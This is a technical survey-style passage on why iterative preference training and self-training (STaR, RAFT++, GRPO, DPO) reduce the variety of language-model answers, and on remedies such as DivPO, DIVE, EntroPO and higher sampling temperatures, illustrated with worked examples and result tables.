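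Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, call this selection bias. They prove that, under the KL-penalised objective, correct responses that start out more probable are more likely to gain probability. They also describe a reinforcement bias: if the verifier has found every correct response, each one gains in proportion to its starting probability. But proportional gains keep the balance between methods the same. If method a rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and method b from 0.1 to 0.2, a is still three times as common. Their measure of diversity is also unchanged, because it depends only on each response's share of the correct total. In their analysis, the loss of diversity therefore comes from the correct responses missing from the sample.

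Such losses add up over the rounds. In an extreme case, the model comes out of each round using methods in the same proportions as the N correct answers it kept. Biologists describe genetic drift the same way. The average proportions stay constant, but the probability that two correct answers use different methods is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round. In the example, this probability starts at 37.5%, and after four rounds it averages 12% with N = 4 and 33% with N = 30. A real model learns from thousands of prompts at once, so luck on a single prompt matters less.

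### One equation, three predictions

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, treat training as a flow of probability between complete solutions. Each solution i has a score φᵢ, and its probability changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ · (φᵢ − average φ)

so solutions with above-average scores become more common. For two solutions, the average cancels:

d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = φ_a − φ_b

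Wrong solutions die out under all three methods that they analyse, but the correct ones behave differently.

- *STaR.* The more common a correct solution is, the higher its score. The log-ratio changes at the rate (p_a − p_b)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of correct solutions. In the example, this is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5, so a pulls ahead, and its growing lead speeds the process up until only a remains.
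- *GRPO.* All correct solutions have the same score, so the rate is zero. Nothing restores the balance after a chance fluctuation, though, and the mix drifts until a few solutions dominate.
- *DPO.* A correct solution's score falls as its probability rises, so the rarer one catches up.

The next table shows how the ratio of a to b changes over time without random noise. The DPO row uses the score from the paper's simulation, −log p. The units of time are arbitrary, so the speeds of different methods aren't comparable.

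| | Initial rate | Start | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | +0.5 | 3 | 5.4 | 12 | 75 |
| GRPO | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DPO | −1.1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The simulation uses twelve solutions in place of a language model. Eight are correct, and these are divided into three groups that stand for strategies. STaR settled on one solution almost immediately. GRPO took a median of about 4,700 steps to do so with 16 samples per step, and with 64 it still hadn't after 5,000 steps. DPO evened out the strategies early. Because the main simulation uses the same scores as the theory, it confirms the algebra but can't show that real models behave this way.

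The STaR equation also fits RAFT better than STaR itself, which sees only one solution per problem in each round.

### The role of sampling frequency

The contrast between STaR and GRPO is surprising because STaR's filter amounts to a form of Reinforce, and with a verifier, GRPO's average gradient for a single prompt points in the same direction. The difference arises because STaR's score includes how often a solution appears among the kept answers, while the scores for GRPO and DPO do not. Under all three methods, however, a solution that appears three times as often gets three times as many updates.

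A different simplified model includes this frequency for every method. Let the policy be a table with one logit per answer, and train it by gradient descent on fresh samples. Under RAFT, Reinforce and GRPO alike, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the log-ratio then changes on average in proportion to

(p_a − p_b) · (1 − ρ)

The methods differ only in speed. If the example's single wrong answer starts with probability 0.6, the ratio of a to b grows from 3 to 8 at 90% accuracy and to 24 at 99%. The factor 1 − ρ slows the narrowing as accuracy rises. In the STaR equation, by contrast, the ratio keeps growing even when every answer is correct and the filter removes nothing, although training a model on all of its own fresh samples has no effect on average.

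DPO doesn't equalise the two methods in this model either. If the pairs come from the starting model, a is the chosen response in three quarters of them, and at the first step its logit rises three times as much as b's. As a's margin grows, DPO gives less weight to the pairs where a is chosen, so b partly catches up. When a's margin reaches 2, the ratio of a to b has risen from 3 to about 5 with β = 1, and to about 400 with β = 0.1. If a and b had been chosen equally often, the ratio would have stayed at 3, because DPO measures changes from the reference model, which gives a three times the probability of b.

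Real networks share weights between answers, so these figures aren't forecasts. But they show that the evening-out depends on how the theory treats sampling frequency.

### Falling entropy in RAFT++

Xiong and colleagues measured policy entropy while comparing methods on maths problems. In both Qwen and LLaMA, it fell much faster under RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, than under GRPO, which also trains against wrong ones. RAFT++ moved away from the initial model faster and led early in training. Its progress slowed noticeably at around iteration 100, once entropy had settled at a low level, and GRPO overtook it by a small margin.

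They attribute the slowdown to a lack of exploration, because a model with low entropy rarely tries a different line of reasoning, so filtering leaves nothing new to reinforce. An experiment on LLaMA supports this. RAFT++ stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by more than 20% since sampling. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, so the limit mainly holds back unlikely tokens. Raising the limit to 28% kept entropy steadier and improved results in the later stages.

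The comparison with GRPO doesn't prove that the wrong answers preserve variety, because RAFT++ also trains on all-correct groups, which GRPO ignores. Those updates cancel on average, but in any one batch they favour the answers that happened to be drawn. Running RAFT++ without the all-correct groups would separate the two explanations.

There is still good reason to expect plausible wrong answers to help. In the earlier example with the tokens "6", "8", "9" and "@", the entropy was 0.81. Pushing down the common mistake "6" raised it to 1.01, because the freed probability spread over the alternatives. Pushing down the gibberish token "@" lowered it to 0.46, because nearly all the probability went to "6". A filter can therefore reduce the model's diversity if it picks gibberish as the rejected response, and increase it if it picks common mistakes.

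### What a flat pass@8 can hide

Entropy doesn't measure whether a model can still solve the problems it used to solve. For that, researchers usually report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Tu and colleagues measured it on MATH-500 before and after one round of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, along with the accuracy of greedy decoding and of a majority vote among eight answers:

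| Pairs | Greedy | Majority of 8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 64.2% | 74.6% | 87.8% |
| Random correct over random wrong | 74.2% | 78.2% | 87.6% |
| Highest over lowest, outcome reward model | 73.6% | 79.6% | 88.8% |
| Highest over lowest, process reward model | 74.6% | 78.4% | 88.6% |

With random pairs, greedy accuracy rose by ten points, while pass@8 fell by 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. The trained model's single answer was about as good as a majority vote by the untrained model. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from more reliably solving problems that the untrained model could already solve some of the time.

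*Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models for logical reasoning that a program can check, found a similar pattern. After DPO, a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly on 97.0% of single attempts, matching the original model's pass@4. The share of problems with all four answers correct rose from 64.1% to 91.7%.

An unchanged pass@8 doesn't mean that the model's answers are as varied as before. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out that, for a problem the model solves with probability p,

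pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Only p matters. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time has the same pass@k whether it uses one method or ten.

A flat average can also hide losses on hard problems. Take an invented test in which 60% of the problems are fairly easy and 40% are hard. Training raises the solve rate on the easy ones from 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers it on the hard ones from 0.02 to 0.005:

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@128 |
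|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 63% | 97% |
| After training | 48% | 62% | 79% |

At k = 8, the gain on the easy problems cancels the loss on the hard ones. At k = 128, the original model solves nearly everything, so the loss becomes obvious.

The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found no consistent loss. Pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose, and when they fell, pass@1 usually fell too. But those values of k are small, and Rath and colleagues cite a larger study by Yue and colleagues (2025) that tested higher ones. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds.

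Neither result settles whether selection reduces diversity in DPO over several rounds. Tu and colleagues report pass@1 in their six-round comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning, but pass@1 can't reveal a loss of diversity, and even measuring pass@8 after every round might miss it.

### Wording, final answers, methods and opinions

A model can lose variety in its wording, final answers, methods or opinions, and each needs a separate measurement. Token entropy, which Xiong and colleagues measured, mostly reflects wording. If a single token in a 200-token solution decides between two equally likely methods, that choice adds only 0.69/200, or about 0.0035, nats to the average entropy per token. The model could therefore abandon one method with hardly any effect on the average.

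Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems and used several measures to compare GRPO with a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that keeps only the shortest correct answer in each group of eight. The first two rows of the table show changes during training, and the rest show results at the end.

| | Shortest correct answer | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
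| Change in different final answers per problem, out of 32 | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Distinct three-word sequences in correct answers | 51.2% | 43.6% |
| pass@1 | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.9% |

The two methods changed variety in opposite directions in all three training runs, but pass@8 and pass@32 hardly differed. Most of the difference in the variety of final answers reflects accuracy, because a maths problem has one correct answer and a model that finds it more often gives the same answer more often. When Rath and colleagues compared four wrong answers per problem, the share of distinct answers was only 2 to 3% lower for GRPO.

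The gap in wording among correct solutions is better evidence. It remained when all the solutions were cut to the same length. The GRPO model had about 11% more correct solutions per problem to pool, and pooling more text produces more repetition, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

These results seem to contradict Xiong and colleagues, who found that training on correct answers alone lowers entropy faster than GRPO does. But the filters were different: RAFT++ keeps every correct answer, while this filter picks the shortest, which may be unlike what the model usually writes. This filter also made the model worse, with pass@1 on GSM8K falling one to two points below its starting value. A model that makes more mistakes often gives more varied answers, so the higher entropy wasn't necessarily useful. The two studies also used different models and prompts. Other work that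 Rath and colleagues cite found that GRPO raised entropy in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

On the hardest MATH-500 problems, GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning at pass@1, but the untrained model had a higher pass@k than both at every k up to 16, so comparing only the trained models would have been misleading. The untrained model's lead over GRPO could be due to chance, but its lead of about three points over rejection-sampling fine-tuning at k = 1, 2 and 4 was statistically significant.

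*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) measured how often final answers were repeated. Over eight attempts at each of 100 MATH-500 problems, 83.3% of the answers were duplicates after GRPO, compared with 58.3% when the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was sampled at a low temperature. This comparison has the same weakness, since part of the increase must come from the GRPO model getting more problems right.

| Source | Measure | What it reflects |
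|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | token entropy | mostly wording |
| Rath and colleagues | token entropy, distinct word sequences | mostly wording |
| Rath and colleagues, *Scalable Power Sampling* | different or duplicate answers | final answers, strongly affected by accuracy |
| Tu and colleagues, *Sequent-Prover*, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* | pass@k | solved problems, not variety |
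| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar | probability of each group of solutions | methods, but only in a simulation |

None of these experiments measured variety of opinion, which maths and logic problems can't test. The formulas suggest that selection could reduce it sharply. If 60% of people prefer one answer to a political question and 40% prefer another, a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model gives the majority's answer a score 0.41 higher. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the best policy for the KL-penalised objective gives the majority's answer 60% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1. A filter that always pairs the highest score with the lowest favours the majority's answer even more, because that answer wins every such pair. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar cite earlier work that calls this kind of loss "preference collapse".

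### Why DPO can still reduce variety

In the theory, DPO makes correct solutions more equally likely, but in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, entropy on maths fell steeply when DPO trained on fresh samples. The two findings concern different quantities, so two solutions can become equally likely even as their wording becomes less varied. The theory also leaves out answers that the filter never selects and the way training on one answer changes others. Another explanation is that common solutions are sampled more often, so they are the chosen response in more pairs. Features of the training procedure could add to the loss of diversity, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

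*Top-score selection* should narrow the choice of solutions. In the running example, A, B and C are all correct, but the highest-over-lowest rule always chooses A, while a random choice among correct answers would use each a third of the time. If the reward model consistently prefers A's style, other styles never become the chosen response. Tu and colleagues' results don't show any resulting loss of coverage after one round, however. These are the averages of pass@8 over their four maths tests:

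| Pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 74.2% | 70.0% | 52.1% |
| Random correct over random wrong | 75.8% | 69.4% | 51.2% |
| Highest over lowest, outcome reward model | 78.0% | 71.3% | 51.8% |
| Highest over lowest, process reward model | 75.4% | 70.6% | 50.2% |

With the outcome reward model, top-score selection did slightly better than random pairs on all three models. The larger gain on Qwen2.5-7B comes mostly from Minerva Math, where pass@8 rose from 35.3% to 47.7%. Top-score selection could still have reduced variety, because pass@8 doesn't fall when a model loses some of its methods for a problem but still solves it.

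*Few pairs per prompt* leave most correct solutions out of the data, so DPO doesn't directly reinforce them, as Pan and colleagues note. With one random pair per prompt, method b from the earlier example would be the chosen response only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, any reinforcement of b would depend on its similarity to a. Using ten pairs, as Pang and colleagues did, makes b more likely to appear at least once. This argument is sound, but none of these experiments varied the number of pairs and measured the effect on variety.

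*A low β* magnifies differences in both frequency and reward. With the reward-model scores of the running example, the KL-penalised objective favours A over B by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 0.1, even though both are correct. A verifier gives A and B the same reward, so β doesn't affect their ratio in the ideal solution, but it does affect the ratio when one of them appears in more pairs. The support for this cause is also mathematical, not experimental.

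*Repeated rounds* have the most direct evidence of a loss of diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall whenever they refreshed the samples, though their comparison with fixed data is less certain because of how they measured entropy for the fixed data. Tu and colleagues got late gains from a higher sampling temperature, which also fits a loss of diversity but doesn't measure it.

The squeezing effect can also narrow a model without new samples or repeated rounds. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment on Pythia-410M, the loss and a fixed set of pairs were enough to move probability to the output that the model already favoured.

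## Selection rules that preserve diversity

A filter can keep an unusual correct answer only if the model has sampled one, so researchers have changed how the model samples as well as how the filter forms pairs. Some have also changed the loss.

### Raising the temperature in later rounds

The sampling temperature T divides every logit before the softmax, so a higher T flattens the next-token distribution. Suppose a single token decides between methods a and b, and that after a few rounds the model would choose b 5% of the time at T = 1. It would choose b 2.5% of the time at T = 0.8 and 9.4% of the time at T = 1.3. The chance of seeing b at least once in 30 samples would be 53% at T = 0.8 and 95% at T = 1.3.

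Pang and colleagues still drew 30 samples in their last two rounds but raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3. They did this to get more wrong answers, not more varied correct ones. Their main experiments don't include a run that stays at 0.8, so a constant temperature might have worked as well.

Tu and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then to 1.2 to get more varied samples. They compare their model with another team's, DPO-R1-Zero. Both were trained by iterative DPO from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but theirs used 8,000 problems and DPO-R1-Zero used 200,000. Their model averaged 48.2% on five tests and DPO-R1-Zero averaged 47.0%, and they suggest that more varied samples explain the lead. Most of that lead comes from AMC23, where the five-point gap is two problems out of 40. The two projects also differed in much more than temperature, so neither study isolates the effect of the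 schedule.

A higher temperature affects every token, not only the one that decides the method. The model makes more mistakes, so the script has to draw more samples to get the same number of correct answers. A verifier keeps garbled answers out of the chosen responses, but they can still become rejected responses and cause the squeezing effect. A script could avoid part of this problem by sampling the chosen responses at a high temperature and the rejected ones at a low temperature.

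### Rare and good over common and bad

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed the selection of pairs and left the DPO loss as it was. Their method, DivPO, works as follows for each prompt:

1. Sample N responses and score them with a reward model.
2. Take the range from the lowest to the highest score, and choose a percentage ρ of it. Responses within ρ of the highest score are good enough to be chosen. Responses within ρ of the lowest are poor enough to be rejected.
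3. Choose the rarest of the good responses.
4. Reject the most common of the poor ones.

At ρ = 0%, this is the usual rule of pairing the highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring response, as the rejected one. At ρ = 50%, every response belongs to one of the two pools.

The researchers tried three measures of rarity. The first is the negative log-probability of the response under the model. The second is based on how often the words of a response occur in the rest of its pool, so a response with infrequent words counts as rare. For the third, a large language model reads the pool and picks the most and the least unusual responses.

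The running example needs rarity values, so suppose that all eight answers have the same length and these negative log-probabilities:

| | A | D | B | E | C | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | correct | wrong | correct | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Reward score | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Rarity | 45 | 47 | 52 | 55 | 60 | 44 | 41 | 400 |

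The scores span five points, so each 10% of ρ is worth half a point:

| ρ | Good enough | Chosen | Poor enough | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A | A | H | H |
| 10% | A, D, B | B | H | H |
| 20% | A, D, B, E | E | H | H |
| 30% | A, D, B, E, C | C | H | H |

At 10%, the rule works as intended and selects B as the preferred response, a correct answer that the model writes less often than A. At 20%, it selects E, a wrong answer, because the reward model gives E an acceptable score and E is rarer than B. The gibberish answer H causes two further problems. It stretches the range, which makes the upper pool too wide, and it is alone in the lower pool, so it becomes the rejected response even though it is the rarest answer.

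If the script removes H first, the range shrinks to two points. At ρ = 30%, the upper pool is then A, D and B, the lower pool is C, F and G, and the pair is B over G. If a verifier replaced the reward model, the pools would be the correct and the wrong answers. Without H, the pair would then be C over G, the most common wrong answer.

### Personas and story keywords

In the first test of DivPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated fictional people in JSON, each with a first name, city of birth and occupation. Before DivPO training, the model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Raising the sampling temperature did not help, because quality dropped sharply.

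A script checked only whether the format was valid, so all valid outputs counted as equally good and both pools contained every one of them. DPO then trained the model to prefer an unusual persona over an equally valid common one. To protect the format, the researchers added pairs that preferred a random valid output over a random invalid one. The table shows results on 10,000 outputs per model, with rarity measured by word frequency. The first column is the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

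| | Different values per valid output | Valid outputs | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| DPO, fresh pairs at every step | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, fresh pairs at every step | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

With fresh pairs, ordinary DPO lost most of the model's variety, while DivPO more than doubled it with almost no loss of validity or reward. The result for DPO on fixed pairs is less clear, because the untrained model produced only about 4,550 valid outputs, and a smaller collection has fewer repeats. In absolute numbers, DPO on fixed pairs gave about 2,000 different values per attribute, compared with about 1,100 for the untrained model. DPO with fresh pairs gave only about 850, so the difference in collection size doesn't explain its loss of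 variety.

The persona task used a single prompt, and its check would not accept a bad persona just because the format was right. The second test was harder for the filter. The model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The researchers drew 100 responses to each of 5,000 titles, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM and built one fixed set of pairs. They then counted the different words in 16 responses to each test title, out of a maximum of 80. The DivPO rows use the model's own probabilities to measure rarity.

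| | Different words | Mean reward | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.175 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.165 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.165 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 0.158 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.145 | 39.7% |

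Lanchantin and colleagues emphasise the result at ρ = 30%, which has 74.6% more distinct words than DPO and a mean reward about 6% lower. They describe the win rates as similar to those of standard methods, which is true at ρ = 10%, but at 30% the win rate is almost 16 points below DPO's. The mean reward understates the loss because any response without exactly five words scores zero. The untrained model probably broke this rule often, so a trained model can have a higher mean reward just by following it.

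At ρ = 1%, DivPO's pairs should be nearly the same as DPO's, yet the model used five fewer words and its win rate was 4.4 points higher, so results can vary by this much for other reasons. The small gain in variety at 10% is therefore uncertain, but the steady rise from 1% to 50% is much too large to be chance. At the same average reward, DivPO also gave at least as many different words as the simpler alternatives of changing β in ordinary DPO or changing the untrained model's temperature.

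The measure of rarity also affects the win rate at a given level of diversity. Word frequency needed ρ = 50% to reach 55.3 different words, with a win rate of 55.0%, whereas the probability measure gave 54.3 words and a win rate of 67.7%. At around 43 or 44 words, frequency had a slightly higher win rate. However, different words don't necessarily express different ideas. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DivPO model used 58 different words, including "perspicacious" and "ennui", while the DPO model used 31, with "witness" in 11 of its 16 lists. Both sets of lists had the same mean reward.

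### A larger pool, old answers and selection for variety

DivPO picks one pair per prompt, so it can't ensure that several chosen answers differ from one another. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, select a varied set. They start from the usual cycle for maths, with up to five correct-over-wrong pairs per problem. They then change the pool of candidates and the choice from it:

1. Sample 50 answers to each problem instead of 10, and add the answers from all earlier rounds.
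2. Turn each answer into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a network that places texts of similar meaning close together, and discard the extreme outliers.
3. Pick one of the remaining answers at random. Then repeatedly add the answer that most increases the variety of the set, until there are enough.

Suppose A and B in the running example solve the problem by the same method and C uses another. If the random first pick is A, the rule adds C before B. But the example has only three correct answers and room for five, so the script takes all three regardless of order. This kind of selection therefore needs a large pool.

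Qin and colleagues added the outlier step after finding early on that selecting for variety alone could lower accuracy. They suspected that the rule was collecting poor answers. They give no figures for this, so it isn't clear how much the step helps. The step may also treat a valid answer as an outlier if it is the only one that uses an unusual method.

Mistral-7B was trained for six rounds with a loss that included the imitation term. The table shows each version's most accurate round with 50 samples per problem. Variety is the share of distinct one- to five-word sequences among correct answers.

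| | GSM8K variety | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K pass@50 | MATH variety | MATH accuracy | MATH pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative DPO | 0.309 | 71.8% | 97.5% | 0.612 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| With answers from earlier rounds | 0.348 | 71.6% | 97.4% | 0.635 | 19.0% | 60.6% |
| With selection for variety | 0.440 | 71.6% | 97.6% | 0.694 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| With both | 0.448 | 72.2% | 97.2% | 0.692 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

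Selection raised variety by 42% on GSM8K and 13% on MATH without a clear change in accuracy. Variety also rose on measures that the selection rule hadn't used, including the number of different equation sequences in GSM8K solutions. Counting equation sequences comes closer to counting different solution methods than counting word sequences does.

The extra variety didn't help the model solve more problems in 50 attempts. On GSM8K there was hardly any room for improvement, but on MATH, where there was plenty, pass@50 fell by two points. That fall may be due to chance, because the standard error is about two points on a test of 500 problems, and the MATH scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of that size.

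Sampling more answers per problem did not preserve variety without a better rule for choosing among them. In ordinary iterative DPO, going from 10 to 50 samples lowered variety on GSM8K from 0.345 to 0.309, probably because more problems could then supply all five pairs, so the model trained on more data and its answers became less varied. Adding answers from earlier rounds without the selection rule raised variety with 50 samples per problem, but with 10 it made little difference on GSM8K and slightly lowered variety on MATH.

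Qin and colleagues also tracked variety from round to round, which gives more direct evidence of narrowing in iterative DPO than entropy or pass@k. Under the ordinary rule, variety fell steadily over the six rounds, and faster with 50 samples than with 10. With both changes, it stayed level or rose. The loss was greatest on easy problems. Variety among correct answers dropped 43.8% on problems the model solved at least 80% of the time, compared with 19.7% on those it solved less than 20% of the time.

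Keeping answers from earlier rounds can preserve variety with less sampling. One version of DIVE drew ten new answers per round and kept the old ones, for a total of 60 per problem. Another drew ten answers in the first round, 20 in the second and so on up to 60, for a total of 210, but used only the latest round's answers. On GSM8K, the first version produced more varied answers throughout. Solution methods that the model abandons early are apparently hard to recover by sampling more later.

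The drawback is stale data, mainly among the rejected answers, which may contain mistakes the current model no longer makes. The experiment can't show how serious this is, because even the ordinary version trained in each round on all the pairs collected so far, and the imitation term in the loss protects the chosen answers in every version.

### Extra weight for rare correct answers in the loss

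A loss can also favour rare answers among the pairs it receives. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, start from the objective behind DPO and add a reward for entropy:

average reward − γ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · entropy(π)

Write ζ for γ + λ. The best policy for this objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(γ/ζ) · exp(reward/ζ)

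If λ is zero, the exponent γ/ζ is 1, and two correct answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. With an exponent below 1, the rarer answer becomes more likely relative to the other. Raising a distribution to the power γ/ζ is like sampling whole responses at a temperature of ζ/γ, which is 1.1 for the team's values of γ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.11. Here a reward term also keeps wrong answers less likely, which raising the sampling temperature alone does not do.

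In the running example, A and C are both correct, with log-probabilities of −45 and −60. If a verifier gives them the same reward, the probability of C relative to A rises about fourfold, but A is still far more likely.

The loss that leads to this policy, called EntroPO, differs from DPO only in how it weights the reference model:

loss = −log σ( ζ · [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] − γ · [log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)] )

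At the first step, π equals π_ref, so the margin is λ times the difference between the two log-probabilities, instead of zero as in DPO. For C over G, the margin is 0.01 × (−19), or −0.19. The pair gets a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, so the change is small for short answers.

This effect can be large for coding agents, whose attempts run to thousands of tokens. A pair starts with a weight of 0.95 if the chosen attempt's log-probability is 300 lower than the rejected one's, and 0.05 if it is 300 higher. Long attempts usually have lower probabilities than short ones, so the loss may favour long attempts as well as original ones.

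Yu and colleagues used EntroPO to train models to repair software, with attempts that passed a project's tests as chosen responses and failed attempts as rejected ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 43.8% after imitation training and 49.8% after EntroPO. When the model made 16 attempts and a selection procedure picked one, it solved 57.7%. With a single attempt, EntroPO also beat the multi-turn DPO loss from *Building Math Agents*, and its lead grew with the number of attempts, as one would expect if its attempts were more varied.

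Across ten attempts at each problem, the hidden vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.864 for EntroPO and 0.913 for multi-turn DPO, which suggests that EntroPO's attempts were more varied. But the average includes failed attempts, so it doesn't confirm the theoretical claim that correct solutions become more varied.

The EntroPO paper also tested whether a higher sampling temperature could replace the new loss. It couldn't, at least with KTO, a relative of DPO that trains on single responses labelled good or bad. When sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.8, a model trained with multi-turn KTO never matched the EntroPO version at 0.7, and its performance declined above 0.9.

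EntroPO needs no additional samples. Its performance was stable over a reasonable range of ζ/γ, but a very large ratio made the gradients vanish. The main gap is that training ran for only one round, on a fixed set of pairs. The researchers suggest that the entropy term could matter more over repeated rounds, but leave this for later work.

### A wider upper limit in RAFT++

Xiong and colleagues took the wider clipping range that kept entropy steadier in RAFT++ from *DAPO*, where it is called "clip higher". It lets a token's probability rise by up to 28% instead of 20%, and leaves the limit on falls at 20%. The limit on falls has no effect in RAFT++, because RAFT++ trains only on correct answers and clipping never blocks an update that raises the probability of a token that has become less likely.

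The difference builds up over rounds. A token whose probability starts at 1% and grows by the maximum each round takes 22 rounds to pass 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

Xiong and colleagues tried the wider limit only on the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model and show its benefits as curves, without held-out scores. When the limit (clipping) was removed entirely, RAFT++ did worse than plain RAFT on Qwen, probably because a few tokens whose probabilities had changed a lot caused oversized updates. The limit therefore stabilises training, and widening it to 28% slightly weakens the protection against such updates. DPO has no such limit, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

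### Does variety make training less stable?

The experiments rarely measured variety and stability together over several rounds:

| Remedy | Evidence on variety | Evidence on stability |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature in later rounds | none | accuracy by round, without a constant-temperature run |
| DivPO | different words and attributes | reward and valid outputs |
| DIVE | several measures over six rounds | accuracy over six rounds |
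| EntroPO | similarity of attempts, one round | solved problems, one round |
| Wider clipping in RAFT++ | token entropy | training reward |

DIVE comes closest to a test, and its accuracy did not fall. None of these comparisons shows how the remedy affected the log-probability of the chosen responses or the distance from the initial model. Likelihood displacement could therefore have begun without reducing accuracy.

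The mechanics of DPO suggest that DivPO, when it measures rarity by probability, should cause less squeezing than the highest-over-lowest rule. It rejects the poor answer that the model is most likely to write, and lowering the probability of a likely mistake spreads probability over the alternatives. This advantage depends on the lower pool containing more than an outlier like H. DivPO's weakness is that a generous ρ lets mediocre answers be chosen, and training then makes them more likely. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response affects DPO more than the quality of the rejected one, which fits the falling win rates in the story task.

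Raising the sampling temperature has the opposite strengths and weaknesses when a verifier filters the answers. The chosen answers must still be correct, but the rejected ones become more unusual. Sampling at a high temperature and then using the most common wrong answer as the rejected one would combine the strengths of both methods, but none of these studies tried it.
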